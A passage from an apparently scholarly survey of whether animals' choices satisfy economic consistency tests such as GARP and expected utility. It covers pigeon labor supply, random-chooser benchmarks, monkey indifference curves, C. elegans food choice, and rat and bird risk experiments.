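Madden, Dake and colleagues (2005), in *Labor Supply and Consumption of Food in a Closed Economy*, measured how much pigeons worked for food as their wage fell to very low levels. Four birds spent 22.5 hours a day in the chamber and earned all their food there, three pellets at a time. The experimenters lowered the wage by raising the work required in steps from 1 peck per pellet to 256. They waited at each step until pecking was stable, which took from 10 to more than 100 sessions. As the wage fell, the birds at first pecked more each day but ate less. At still lower wages, they generally pecked less as well.

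The birds' later behavior does not fit fatigue as an explanation for the fall. At the highest requirement, exactly 768 pecks for every three pellets, their weights fell to about 70 percent of what they had weighed when food was free. The experimenters stopped this condition early for two birds, after seven sessions for one and five for the other, and switched both to a random ratio that required the same number of pecks on average. In the first session after the switch, one bird pecked more than 128,000 times and the other more than 97,000, and both ate at least twice as much as before, so they had not reached a physical limit under the fixed requirement. Their earlier weight loss is also some evidence against the minimum-needs hypothesis, although there were too few sessions to show whether they would eventually have worked harder.

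When a pellet required an average of 64 pecks or more, all four birds consistently pecked and ate more on random ratios than on fixed ones. The simple wage model has trouble explaining this too, since the average wage was the same. Madden and colleagues point out that a random ratio sometimes delivers food after only a few pecks, and that animals give extra weight to rewards that come quickly. If they are right, the model needs to include when the food arrives as well as the average wage.

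At low prices the two kinds of schedule gave similar results. Kagel and Battalio describe a related experiment from 1979 in which Allison, Miller and Wozny gave rats 5 licks of water for 5 lever presses, 10 for 10, or 20 for 20. When the water was right beside the lever, the rats worked at about the same rate in each case. The average wage therefore predicts how fast the animals work well over part of the range.

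### Whether the animals perceive the wage

Morgan and Tustin (1992), in *The Perception and Efficiency of Labour Supply Choices by Pigeons*, reanalyzed a 1982 experiment by Hunter and Davison in which pigeons pecked discs that required different amounts of force and gave access to food on different terms. They estimated the least tiring way to divide pecks between the discs for any given rate of food and found that the birds came close to it, so the birds' behavior reflected both the food and the effort. An animal could respond this efficiently without understanding the schedule that determines how much food its work earns.

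Morgan and Tustin also showed that their economic model predicts behavior consistent with melioration, a rival theory in which an animal keeps shifting toward whichever option currently gives the better return. This only requires the animal to compare recent returns, so high efficiency is weak evidence that a pigeon perceives the whole wage schedule or plans how much to earn in a session.

Reinagel suggests that rats also decide from moment to moment, starting another trial when one more drop seems worth the effort. In two-hour sessions, the model's estimate of the value of another trial halved after 39 trials for one rat and 22 for another. Each had drunk only 0.9 milliliters by then, and the rats' actual work also slowed early in the session. Reinagel hypothesizes that certain neurons in the subfornical organ, a brain structure involved in thirst, compute this value. In mice, the activity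 of these neurons drops soon after drinking begins, long before the body is rehydrated, and thirsty mice will not drink if experimenters suppress this activity. If the hypothesis is right, part of the utility function describes an internal state that drives the rat's choices. Testing the hypothesis directly would require recording from these neurons and manipulating them while rats work for water.

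## What random and mechanical choosers can produce

Rats and pigeons usually take less of a good when its price rises, but animals without preferences would on average do the same. Gary Becker made this argument about human shoppers in a 1962 article. *Conducta irracional y teoría económica*, the Spanish translation, describes households that choose at random, with every basket on the budget line equally likely. A single household may buy anything it can afford, but the average over many households is close to the middle of the line, which contains less of a good when its price rises.

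Suppose a rat has *M* presses to divide between root beer at *p* presses a cup and Tom Collins mix at *q* presses a cup. If it uses a share *a* of its presses on root beer, it gets *aM*/*p* cups of root beer and (1 − *a*)*M*/*q* cups of mix. If *a* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, it averages one half, so the rat gets an average of *M*/(2*p*) cups of root beer. With 60 presses and root beer at ten presses a cup, the rat averages three cups of root beer. At twenty presses a cup, it averages one and a half.

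*Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior* (Peck, 2004) gives this derivation and shows that average demand falls as the price rises even if choices are not uniformly spread, as long as the average share stays the same when prices and allowances change. Peck also simulated random buyers with 100 to spend. When the price fell from 2 to 1, their average purchase rose from about 23 units to 43, although 4 of the 14 buyers whose choices appear in the paper bought less.

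Even when price changes are compensated, random choosers can behave on average as the theory requires. If root beer takes ten presses a cup and mix takes five, rats choosing at random with 60 presses average three cups of root beer and six of mix. If root beer drops to five presses, the compensated allowance is 45 presses, and the new average is 4.5 cups of each. The rats take more of the good whose price fell, as the theory predicts. Individual random choosers, however, often fail the test. When each one's allowance is adjusted to its own first basket and one price doubles or halves, about 39 percent violate the weak axiom. In one of Peck's simulations, the averages of ten random choosers still violated it, but those of fifty did not.

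Becker's second kind of household is inert and repeats its last purchase whenever it can. After a price increase, households that had bought little of the good can keep buying the same basket, while those that had bought a lot can no longer afford theirs. In one of Becker's examples, the second group moves to the middle of the new budget line, and a 10 percent price increase reduces average purchases by about 30 percent. Inertia can therefore make a group look very sensitive to price. A single inert animal would not respond to a compensated price change, since it could still obtain its old basket. It would also pass the test, because repeating a choice never contradicts the earlier one.

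The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had explained how buyers respond to prices but not where the prices come from. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) reports Kirzner's view that someone, presumably a firm, still has to notice changes and set prices rationally. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) adds that, for Kirzner, prices move toward the right level only if people learn from plans that failed. In an operant chamber, however, the experimenter sets the prices, so Kirzner's objection does not defend the animal results against Becker's argument.

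### Fixed rules that fit a utility function

Some mechanical rules pass GARP perfectly, even for a single animal. Suppose a rat always presses the left lever, which delivers root beer. All its choices fit a utility function that counts cups of root beer and gives a tiny weight to the other drink.

A rat that always uses half its allowance of presses on each drink also passes. The presses it uses on the two drinks add up to a fixed total, so their product is greatest when they are equal. That product is *xy*, where *x* and *y* are the amounts of the two drinks, multiplied by both prices. Prices are constant along a budget line, so the rat maximizes *xy* on every budget line, even if it hasn't noticed which drink is which.

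Swapping the drinks between the levers can expose the first rule. Suppose the left lever requires ten presses a cup, the right lever requires five, and the rat has 60 presses. It takes six cups of root beer when root beer is on the left, and six cups of mix after the swap. Each time, it could have had the other basket for 30 presses, so the two choices violate GARP.

Under the second rule, the share of presses on each drink stays constant, but several of the rats described earlier changed their shares. When Sarbaum and colleagues doubled the size of the orange drops, one rat cut strawberry's share of its presses from 57 to 35 percent. Giffen rat 543 raised quinine water's share from 35 to 78 percent when its allowance fell. Constant shares would also make rats equally sensitive to the price of necessities and luxuries, which they were not.

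Even so, a very simple rule can respond to prices. A rat that pressed each lever in proportion to the size of its drops would maximize √*x* + √*y*, so it too would pass GARP. If it also favored strawberry as much as the rat in the experiment did at first, strawberry's share would fall to about 40 percent, close to the 35 percent observed. An animal that passes GARP and responds to prices may therefore be comparing baskets, or it may just be responding to the size of each drop.

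### Test power

A consistency test is only informative if an inconsistent chooser would probably fail it. The test's power is the probability that a chooser who picks at random will fail. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used Becker's random household as the benchmark. The researcher simulates many such choosers on the experiment's budget lines and counts how many violate GARP.

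Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, calculated Bronars's measure for two experiments on people. In one, participants divided money between themselves and someone else, and 9 percent of them violated GARP, compared with 75 percent of simulated random choosers. In the other, participants traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, and 44 percent of them violated GARP, compared with 91 percent of random choosers. Most participants in both experiments were more consistent than random choosers.

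How often random choosers fail depends heavily on the number and position of the budget lines. Lines that never cross cannot reveal a violation, and in one simple example with two crossing lines, random choosers fail only about 12 percent of the time. Forgiving small violations also lets more random choosers pass. If an efficiency index of at least 0.95 counts as a pass, the proportion of random choosers who fail drops from 75 to 59 percent in the first experiment and from 91 to 80 percent in the second. *Full-scale Real Tests of Consumer Behavior using Experimental Data* (Mattei, 2000) found that most of the inconsistencies among about 450 people disappeared once near-optimal choices counted as consistent, but random choice then did almost as well.

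Four pigeons passed the compensated wage test by pecking less. If half of the new budget line counts as consistent, a random bird would pass half the time, and four random birds would all pass one time in 16. The odds depend on how much the real birds worked at first. If they worked a third of the maximum, four random birds would all pass one time in 81, but at two thirds they would do so about one time in five. Repeating the test at other wages makes a lucky result less likely, but it cannot exclude a systematic rule, such as pecking less whenever portions are small, which would let all the birds pass every time.

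Andreoni and colleagues criticize Bronars's measure for ignoring where people actually choose. If nobody chooses near the point where the lines cross, the test may miss inconsistent behavior even though it would catch someone choosing uniformly along the line. They therefore also simulate choosers by drawing at random from real participants' choices on each line. In their two-line example, the power is either 25 percent or zero, depending on those choices, compared with 12 percent on Bronars's measure.

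Animal experiments have a further difficulty, because a basket is the total of many separate presses. Suppose a rat with 80 presses uses 40 on each of two drinks. The experimenter then halves the drop size of one drink and raises the allowance to 120 presses to compensate. The rat violates the weak axiom only if it now uses more than 80 presses on the drink with smaller drops. A chooser who picks uniformly from the new budget line violates the axiom one time in three. A rat that chooses a lever at random for each press does so less than one time in ten thousand, because its presses nearly always divide fairly evenly. Bronars's measure therefore greatly overstates how often such a test would detect random pressing.

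### Random choice as a rival explanation

Researchers can also compare random choice directly with utility maximization. Battalio and colleagues did this in the 1987 study that favored minimum needs, which included generalized versions of Becker's model and of the matching law, a psychological theory that animals divide their behavior in proportion to the rewards it brings. They also found statistically significant differences in taste between subjects. Becker's original model does not allow for such differences, because all uniformly random choosers have the same average shares. The differences are therefore better evidence against pure chance than a falling demand curve is. However, a subject that secured its minimum needs and then spent the rest of its allowance at random would, on average, look like a maximizer with minimum needs. A good fit therefore does not show that the subject ranks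 all the baskets available to it.

Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, survey six demand experiments that used Becker's model as the rival hypothesis. They conclude that the as-if defense of maximization, which requires only that choices fit the theory, is weak in several ways and has had a bad influence on how researchers design experiments. This may be because a researcher who only wants choices that fit the theory has little reason to look for conditions in which maximization and random choice predict different results.

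Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, use random behavior rather than utility maximization as the null hypothesis. They reject it only if the choices are consistent enough to support approximate utility maximization. Finding no violations with a weak test therefore does not count as evidence for maximization. But rejecting random behavior does not rule out a fixed rule whose choices fit a utility function exactly.

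### Markets of random traders

Becker did not explain where prices come from, but later work showed that random traders can also generate orderly prices. In a double auction, buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place when a buyer and a seller agree. The economist Vernon Smith had found in 1962 that people trading this way in experiments soon reached prices close to those that supply-and-demand theory predicts.

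In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the people with "zero-intelligence traders", programs that chose bids and asking prices at random. A budget constraint kept the programs from trading at a loss, so a buyer could not bid more than the good was worth to it, and a seller could not ask less than its cost. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer report that after a few rounds, the programs' prices resembled those of human traders and came close to equilibrium, the price at which supply equals demand. The programs also achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, which is economists' measure of efficiency in such a market.

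Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten replied that random traders' prices converge on equilibrium only under certain supply and demand curves. Suppose each seller has one unit that cost 50, each buyer wants one unit and values it at 100, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to 50. Random traders who cannot make a loss will trade at prices between 50 and 100, so their average price stays above 50. Yet every trade creates a total gain of 50, so the market is fully efficient once every buyer has bought a unit. High efficiency therefore does not show that the traders found the equilibrium price or were looking for it.

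The order in these markets comes largely from the limits on the traders. The experimenters assigned the programs' values and costs, and the ban on losses makes the programs' trades reflect those numbers. Because the bids are random, they are not evidence of preferences. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)*, a 2018 essay on Becker's article, similarly concludes that if people's choices need not reflect their preferences, economists cannot use market prices and quantities to infer how well off people are.

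Becker accepted that a downward-sloping market demand curve cannot be used to tell whether households are rational. The same applies to an average over many rats, or to one rat's total over many presses. To show that an animal has preferences, an experiment therefore has to examine that animal's individual choices in conditions where preferences would lead to different choices than random pressing or simple rules would.

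## Full consistency tests in monkeys and a nematode worm

A rat's basket is the sum of many separate presses, which makes it hard to tell preference from chance. Experimenters can avoid this problem by letting an animal choose between complete baskets, as Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) did with two rhesus monkeys in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles of revealed preference theory*.

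On each trial, a touchscreen showed two bundles of the same two drinks in different amounts, with the amount of each drink shown by the height of a bar. The monkey touched one bundle and received both of its drinks, the second half a second after the first. Every choice required the same arm movement, so differences in effort could not affect the result. The monkeys had no budget to spend, unlike the capuchins described later, which traded tokens for food.

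### How the experimenters found the indifference curves

Suppose one bundle contains only 0.6 milliliters of blackcurrant juice. The other contains 0.1 milliliters of grape juice plus an amount of blackcurrant juice that the experimenters vary from trial to trial. The monkey nearly always takes the mixture when it contains plenty of blackcurrant, and nearly always takes the plain blackcurrant when the mixture contains very little. At some amount in between, it chooses each bundle half the time. If that amount is 0.4 milliliters, then 0.1 milliliters of grape juice makes up for the missing 0.2 milliliters of blackcurrant.

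Finding one indifference point took 80 trials. The experimenters tested five amounts, alternated the sides on which the bundles appeared, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the choice frequencies. They then raised the amount of grape juice by another 0.1 milliliters and repeated the procedure. Joining the points gave an indifference curve. The two monkeys' choices yielded 660 points and 53 curves.

If two curves crossed, the bundle at the crossing would be as good as every bundle on both, even though some bundles on one curve contain more of both drinks than some on the other. The monkeys' curves for a given pair of drinks did not cross. Their slopes depended on the drinks. One monkey gave up about 0.2 milliliters of blackcurrant juice for 0.1 of grape juice, while the other gave up about 0.2 of blackcurrant juice for 0.4 of water. When both drinks were blackcurrant juice, the exchange rate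 was close to one for one, as it should be. A monkey that picked the bundle with the taller bars would have traded every pair of drinks one for one, so this rule cannot explain the results.

The curves also depended on the drinks offered. When the experimenters added flavor enhancers, the monkeys were satisfied with less juice in a mixture than they would have needed of either juice alone. With lemon juice, yogurt or salt water, the curves sloped upward, because the monkeys accepted more of these only if they also got more blackcurrant juice. A monkey that had already drunk a lot of grape juice would give up less blackcurrant juice to get more of it, so a curve describes a monkey's preferences in a particular bodily state.

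These results come from thirsty monkeys with months of practice. On some days, often Mondays after a weekend with free water, saliva tests showed that the monkeys were unusually well hydrated. Their performance was generally inconsistent on those days, and the experimenters discarded the curves. In an early test with an inexperienced monkey, the curve depended on which end the experimenters started from, but this did not happen again with the experienced monkeys. Practice may have taught the monkeys what the bars meant, or it may have helped form the preferences that the experiment then measured.

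### Preference as a probability

Even a monkey with a clear favorite sometimes chose the other bundle. Under the strict theory, each such reversal would be a contradiction. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues planned to record from neurons, which required many repetitions of the same choice, so they defined a monkey as preferring one bundle to another if it chose that bundle more than half the time when only those two were available.

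A monkey could still fail the test under this definition. If it chose at random, it would take every bundle half the time, whatever the bundle contained, so the experimenters could not have drawn any curves. But the definition does not distinguish a monkey that has a fixed ranking and makes mistakes from one whose ranking changes from trial to trial.

Pastor-Bernier, Volkmann and colleagues (2020), in *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, used the same method with 24 people who chose between milkshakes, and found that the people's trade-offs were about as precise as the monkeys'. The researchers call preferences "revealed" only in the sense that they are inferred from choices, and leave open whether people construct their preferences at the moment of choosing. They say they left out budgets because these would have made neuronal recordings in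 comparable monkey experiments harder to interpret.

### Predictions, transitivity and the weak axiom

An indifference curve is more convincing if it predicts choices that the experimenters did not use to draw it. For each pair of drinks, Pastor-Bernier and colleagues fitted a single family of curves with the same shape and used it to predict 228 new points of equal choice. The average error was 0.02 milliliters when they left out single points, and 0.04 milliliters when they left out a whole curve and predicted points on it from the others. Both errors are similar to the uncertainty in measuring a point.

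To test transitivity, the experimenters took bundles from successively higher curves and checked whether the monkeys also ranked the more distant pairs correctly. In one version, one drink decreased from curve to curve while the other increased, so a monkey that attended only to the decreasing drink would get the order wrong. In six such tests, the monkeys chose the lower-ranked bundle on average in 0 to 13 percent of trials. In 41 tests where both drinks increased together, the rate was 0 to 6.25 percent. In another 106 tests, where the experimenters inferred part of the ranking from the amount of one drink, it was 0.4 to 8.5 percent. A random chooser would have chosen wrongly half the time.

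The weak axiom test used economist Kenneth Arrow's version of the axiom, which requires that the best option in a set remain the best in any smaller set that still contains it. The experimenters placed two bundles on the same curve and a third well above it. Across 1,438 choices, the monkeys took the third bundle most often, both when offered all three and when offered it with just one other. This was an easy test because the third bundle was so much better than the others.

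A related test used options that were closer in value. Monkeys should choose each of three bundles on the same indifference curve a third of the time. At 33 new points, this even split occurred within about 0.04 milliliters of where the curve predicted. When the experimenters added 0.1 milliliters of each drink to the middle bundle, the monkeys chose it 52 percent of the time. When they removed 0.1 milliliters of each, its share fell to 26 percent, though the decrease narrowly missed statistical significance.

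### Neurons that follow the curves

In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) looked for neurons whose activity matched the monkeys' indifference curves. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps process rewards. A neuron qualified if its activity rose or fell steadily from lower to higher curves but did not differ significantly between bundles on the same curve. When monkeys chose between two bundles that both contained drinks, 152 of the 391 neurons active during the task qualified. Another 57 did not qualify because their activity also changed along the curves.

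Failing to find a difference in a neuron's responses to two bundles is weak evidence that it responds to both alike. However, a computer program that received the activity of many qualifying neurons could tell apart bundles on different curves with over 80 percent accuracy, but did no better than chance with bundles on the same curve. The researchers also recorded from 56 neurons during a test of Arrow's axiom. Thirty of them responded most strongly to the monkey's favorite bundle whether two or three bundles were available.

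This is evidence that a monkey's brain contains something like the single scale that a utility function describes, but recordings cannot show that these neurons cause the choices. About a third of the qualifying neurons tracked the value of the bundle the monkey went on to choose, so their activity could partly reflect a decision made elsewhere.

### A worm between two streams of food

Katzen and colleagues tested whether the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, makes choices between two kinds of bacteria that satisfy GARP. They classed one food as high quality and the other as medium quality because worms grow faster on the first. A vacuum clamp in a small chip held each worm by the middle at the border between two streams, one carrying each food, with its head free to swing between them.

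A worm eats by contracting its throat, and each contraction, or pump, swallows a small volume of liquid. Electrodes in the chip recorded the pumps, and a camera showed which stream the head was in. Pumps play the role of money because the worm cannot feed in both streams at once, so a pump spent on one food is unavailable for the other. The price of a food is the number of pumps needed per bacterium. Doubling the food's density halves that price, assuming every pump takes in the same volume.

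The researchers first put a single food in both streams and varied its density. Elasticity was about −2.2 for the better food and −1.9 for the other, so a 1 percent price increase reduced intake by about 2 percent. Half of this effect would occur even in a worm that pumped at a constant rate (an elasticity of −1), because thinner food brings in less per pump. The other half occurred because the worms started pumping sooner and pumped faster in denser food. Katzen and colleagues suggest that demand is so elastic because worms thrive on about 80 percent of the bacterial species in their habitat and can easily replace any one of them.

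They then offered both foods at seven combinations of densities, each for 12 minutes. Worms pumped at different rates, so the researchers measured the share of pumps spent on each food. Let *f* be the share spent on the better food, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the densities of the better and the other food. Up to a scale factor, the worm eats

*x* = *fd*₁ and *y* = (1 − *f*)*d*₂

so *x*/*d*₁ + *y*/*d*₂ = 1, which is a budget line with 1/*d*₁ and 1/*d*₂ as prices. As the better food became relatively denser, the worms spent a larger share of pumps on it. When it was thin enough, they spent most of their pumps on the food they otherwise liked less. The average choices on the seven lines did not violate GARP, either in worms with earlier experience of the two foods or in worms without it.

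### How much the worm test could detect

Katzen and colleagues calculated that a chooser picking a random share on each of the seven lines would pass with probability 0.87, which makes the lines a weak test. They therefore turned to a set of eleven lines from experiments on people, which a random chooser would pass with probability only 0.06. They fitted a curve relating the worms' share of pumps to the ratio of the two densities, and used it to predict what worms would choose on these lines rather than testing them. The predicted choices contained no violations, and they still passed at least 98 percent of the time when the researchers added random variation.

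A proof in the same paper shows that the prediction could hardly have failed. Suppose the better food becomes denser and the other food thinner, so that the old and new budget lines cross. A worm's choices would be inconsistent only if it ate more of the better food than the amount at the crossing on the old line, and less than that amount on the new one. But if its share of pumps on the better food stays the same or rises, it must eat more of that food on the new line than on the old. A worm whose share never falls as a food becomes relatively denser will therefore pass GARP on any set of lines. The fitted curve has this property, so the eleven lines added no independent test.

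The curve has the form *f*/(1 − *f*) = *c*(*d*₁/*d*₂)^*s*, where *c* measures how much the worm favors the better food and *s* measures how strongly it responds to density. A worm that followed this formula exactly would maximize *βx*^*ρ* + (1 − *β*)*y*^*ρ*, where *β* depends on *c* and *s*, and *ρ* = *s*/(1 + *s*). Katzen and colleagues report that the worms' choices fit a standard utility function of this type, which economists also use for people. A very simple response to density can produce a good fit. If *c* and *s* are both 1, the worm divides its pumps in proportion to the densities and maximizes √*x* + √*y*, like the hypothetical rat that pressed each lever in proportion to the size of its drops.

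A further weakness is that each worm faced only one budget line, so no worm could contradict itself. The researchers did this to avoid changes in a worm's choices as it became full. They found consistency only in averages over groups of 6 to 28 worms, and such averages can be consistent when individuals are not. For example, if worms fed in only one stream at a time and were more likely to pick the better food when it was denser, the average share of feeding on that food would rise smoothly with its density, and the averages would pass GARP. But one of these worms, tested on two crossing budget lines, might feed only on the better food when that was thin and only on the other food when that was thin, which would violate GARP. Real worms ate some of both foods, so the example exaggerates the problem, but only repeated tests on the same worm could show whether individuals choose consistently.

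The calculation for random choosers also leaves out this averaging, since it assumes one random choice per line, whereas each data point came from several worms. The average choice of many random worms would lie near the middle of every line and pass even the eleven-line test. The real worms were clearly not choosing at random, because they shifted their pumps toward denser food, but that shows a response to price and is not evidence from GARP. Katzen and colleagues submitted the paper under a title that said worms choose "exactly as if" maximizing utility, and the published title leaves out "exactly".

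The monkey experiment also used averages, but it averaged over each monkey's own trials. It therefore supports a ranking for each monkey, though only one based on how often the monkey chose each bundle. The worm experiment used crossing budget lines, which the monkey experiment lacked, but it supports a ranking only for a typical worm.

### Head bends, learning and dopamine

Worms pumped at nearly the same rate in both foods, so their choices depended almost entirely on how long they kept their heads in each stream. A crawling worm swings its head from side to side and bends it further in the direction where an attractive smell is getting stronger. Katzen and colleagues propose that this steering produced the choices. Some smell-sensing neurons would extend a bend into the better stream, others would cut short a bend into the worse one, and the combined effect would grow with the difference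 between the streams.

They recorded from one of these neurons, called AWC, which earlier work had shown can cut head bends short. It responded strongly when the food changed from high to medium quality, as the proposal requires. But its activity did not track the utility of the mixture the worms chose, or any other measure of value the researchers tried. They suspect that other neurons also contribute, but they did not record from those. Unlike the monkey recordings, the worm recordings provide no evidence of a common scale of value in the brain.

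Part of the worms' preference is learned. In earlier experiments, newly hatched worms at first gathered equally in patches of the two foods, then came to favor the better one over about a day. Katzen and colleagues kept older worms on a plate with patches of both foods for 18 to 24 hours, and these worms later preferred the better food more strongly than untrained worms did. The effect appeared even when a poison in the patches stopped worms at the first food they reached, so training had probably changed how they responded to the foods' smells.

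Mutant worms with very little dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, had weaker preferences than normal worms, and training did not detectably strengthen those preferences. A similar mutant spent as much time on food as normal worms, so less exposure to food probably does not explain the difference. This suggests that dopamine is needed to form or express memories of food quality. But the tests used patches of food on plates and in mazes, so they do not show whether worms without normal dopamine would still satisfy GARP.

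### Consistency without reasoning

The worms were apparently not maximizing how much they ate, since they would then have fed only in the denser stream. They were not simply maximizing growth either, because the two foods support such similar growth rates that the denser one would always have been the better choice at the unequal densities tested. Katzen and colleagues suggest that worms may benefit from variety or from checking whether something better has appeared on the other side. Worms may also be unable to reverse a head bend quickly enough to stay in one stream, in which case their apparent taste for mixtures would be partly due to a physical limitation.

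Katzen and colleagues call choices that satisfy GARP technically rational. They distinguish this from psychological rationality, which means reaching decisions by reasoning, and from biological rationality, which means choosing what best serves survival and reproduction. None of the three requires either of the others. The researchers claim only technical rationality for the worm, and they prove that when there are two foods, a steering reflex that responds more strongly to denser food is enough to produce it.

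## Choices between gambles in rats, birds and monkeys

GARP concerns choices whose results are certain. An experimenter can make the results uncertain by having a lever deliver food only some of the time. Economists then need a more demanding theory, which an animal can violate in more ways.

### Expected utility and the independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the standard theory, expected utility, in 1944. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Suppose a rat's utilities for zero, two and four pellets are 0, 3 and 5. It prefers two pellets for certain, with a utility of 3, to an equal chance of four pellets or none, with an expected utility of 2.5, although both options deliver two pellets on average. Such a rat is risk-averse,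 and one that prefers the gamble is risk-seeking.

Only the order of the utility numbers mattered for baskets of goods, but for gambles their spacing matters too. Squaring this rat's numbers gives 0, 9 and 25, which preserves the order but makes the gamble worth 12.5, more than the 9 for two certain pellets.

*Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, by Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues, lists four axioms that together are equivalent to maximizing expected utility, so transitivity alone is not enough. Completeness requires the chooser to rank any two options. Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that, for the same chooser, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that a chooser who prefers A to B still prefers A when the experimenter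 mixes both options with the same third gamble in the same proportions.

Independence is the axiom people most famously violate. Suppose a chooser can have three pellets for certain or an 80 percent chance of four. Now the experimenter divides both probabilities by four, so the choice is between a 25 percent chance of three pellets and a 20 percent chance of four. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, choosing the three certain pellets means that *u*(3) > 0.8*u*(4). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25*u*(3) > 0.2*u*(4), so the chooser should pick the chance of three pellets in the second choice. Many people who take the certain reward in the first choice switch to the larger one in the second. This is the common-ratio version of a paradox that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

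Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, explains the switch by assuming that people weight probabilities unevenly. Suppose a chooser values pellets by their number but treats 80 percent as 70, 25 percent as 28, and 20 percent as 25. The first choice is then between values of 3 and 2.8, and the second between 0.84 and 1, so the chooser switches.

### Allais-type tests in rats

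An experimenter can describe the odds to a person but not to a rat. Kalenscher and Van Wingerden explain that animals have to learn probabilities as frequencies, so an 80 percent chance of food means food on about eight trials out of ten. They think this probably involves different mental processes from reading a stated probability. Kagel, Battalio and Green (1995) write in *Choices over uncertain outcomes* that psychologists in the 1960s mostly studied a simpler question, whether animals choose the more likely of two identical rewards.

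In *Experimental studies of individual choice behavior in uncertain contexts*, MacDonald (1984) designed three experiments with rats. In one, the rats chose between food gambles with the same average but different spreads. A risk-averse rat should rank these from the steadiest to the most variable, so the design could test transitivity as well as attitude to risk. Another copied the conditions under which people reliably violate independence (the Allais pattern). The experiments on people usually used imaginary payoffs. If carelessness about imaginary money caused the Allais pattern, hungry rats choosing between real meals should not show it.

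Battalio, Kagel and MacDonald reported in 1985 that rats choosing between food rewards violated the independence axiom in the same direction as people. In *Tests of 'fanning out' of indifference curves* (1990), they found common-ratio violations over losses, both in rats and in people who faced real losses.

The same experiments tested an explanation proposed by the economist Mark Machina, that choosers become more risk-averse as the gambles on offer improve. This would make them cautious in the first choice above and bolder in the second. For losses, both rats and people systematically departed from this prediction when the worst outcome was very likely. MacDonald, Kagel and Battalio (1991), in *Animals' Choices over Uncertain Outcomes*, found that the prediction also failed in rats when the best outcome was very likely. Their rats also violated betweenness, a weaker requirement that a mixture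 of two gambles rank between the two. This result favors alternatives to expected utility that don't require betweenness.

Alternatively, the rats may not have learned the odds well enough. After 100 trials on each of two levers, one that delivers food 25 percent of the time will on average have done so five more times than one that delivers it 20 percent of the time. That difference has a standard deviation of about six. A rat could therefore treat the two levers as equally likely to deliver food and choose the one with more pellets, which would produce the Allais pattern without any unusual preference. *Risky choice* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz, 2022) mentions insufficient learning as a known concern about the rodent tests.

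Later work suggests that distorted probabilities and learning both affect rats' choices. In 2019 Christine Constantinople, Alex Piet and Carlos Brody gave rats choices between guaranteed and uncertain rewards, and found that the choices fitted a model with the curved utilities and distorted probabilities of prospect theory. But the rats also responded to what had happened on earlier trials, which a fixed ranking of gambles would not predict. A model in which the rats kept learning from the subjective value of each reward reproduced both findings.

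### The energy-budget rule

Gregory (1995) describes a rule from the biologist Thomas Caraco that an animal should avoid risk when the average return covers its energy needs and seek risk when it does not. Suppose a small bird needs 30 seeds to survive the night. One patch reliably yields 25 seeds, and another yields 15 or 35 with equal probability. Both average 25, but the bird will certainly die if it chooses the steady patch and has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the variable one. If it needs only 20 seeds, it will certainly survive at the steady patch but may die at the variable one.

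The rule is compatible with expected utility. If surviving has a utility of 1 and dying a utility of 0, a bird that gambles only when it is starving maximizes expected utility whether or not it is starving. Its choices are consistent because the value of a given number of seeds depends on the bird's state.

Caraco and colleagues tested the rule in 1980 with juncos, small North American songbirds that chose between a steady number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. The birds tended to prefer the steady option when they could expect to meet their energy needs, and the variable one when they could not. The rule became influential because it predicted this reversal, which a fixed dislike of risk could not explain.

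Later evidence was less favorable to the energy-budget rule. Across 59 studies published by 1996, animals facing variable amounts of food were usually risk-averse and sometimes indifferent, and their preference depended on their energy budget in only some of the studies. When the delay before the food varied instead, animals always preferred the variable option. The rule does not explain this preference, because it implies that well-fed animals should avoid variable delays too. In 2013 Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden also concluded that the rule had weak support.

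Some of the failures may be due to the design of the experiments. An animal that makes many small choices a day receives close to the average whichever option it prefers. If a bird chooses 100 times between two seeds and an equal chance of four or none, both options yield about 200 seeds, and the gamble's total typically varies by only about 20. Unless the bird needs close to 200 seeds, its chance of surviving hardly depends on what it chooses. But this cannot explain why animals in such experiments usually have a clear preference.

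### Memory and timing as rival explanations

That preference could come from how animals remember quantities. Suppose memories of large amounts are more blurred than memories of small ones, and an animal chooses by recalling one past outcome of each option. One option always gives six pellets, and the other gives either two or ten. When the animal recalls the two, the steady option almost always seems better. When it recalls the ten, the variable option usually seems better, but the memory is blurred enough that the steady option sometimes does, so the animal picks the steady option more than half the time. With delays of six seconds against two or ten, the same process makes the variable option seem shorter more than half the time, so the animal prefers it.

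This explains both main results without a utility function for risk. Kalenscher and Van Wingerden note that skewed memories can explain risk aversion as well as a curved fitness function can, but explain risk-seeking less well.

Another explanation is that animals may calculate a rate for each food item and average those rates. To maximize its food over the day, an animal should instead divide total food by total time. If one pellet arrives after either 2 or 18 seconds, equally often, the total rate is one pellet per 10 seconds, the same as with a fixed 10-second wait. But the average of the separate rates is 0.28 pellets per second, compared with 0.1 for the fixed wait, so an animal using that average would strongly prefer the variable delay.

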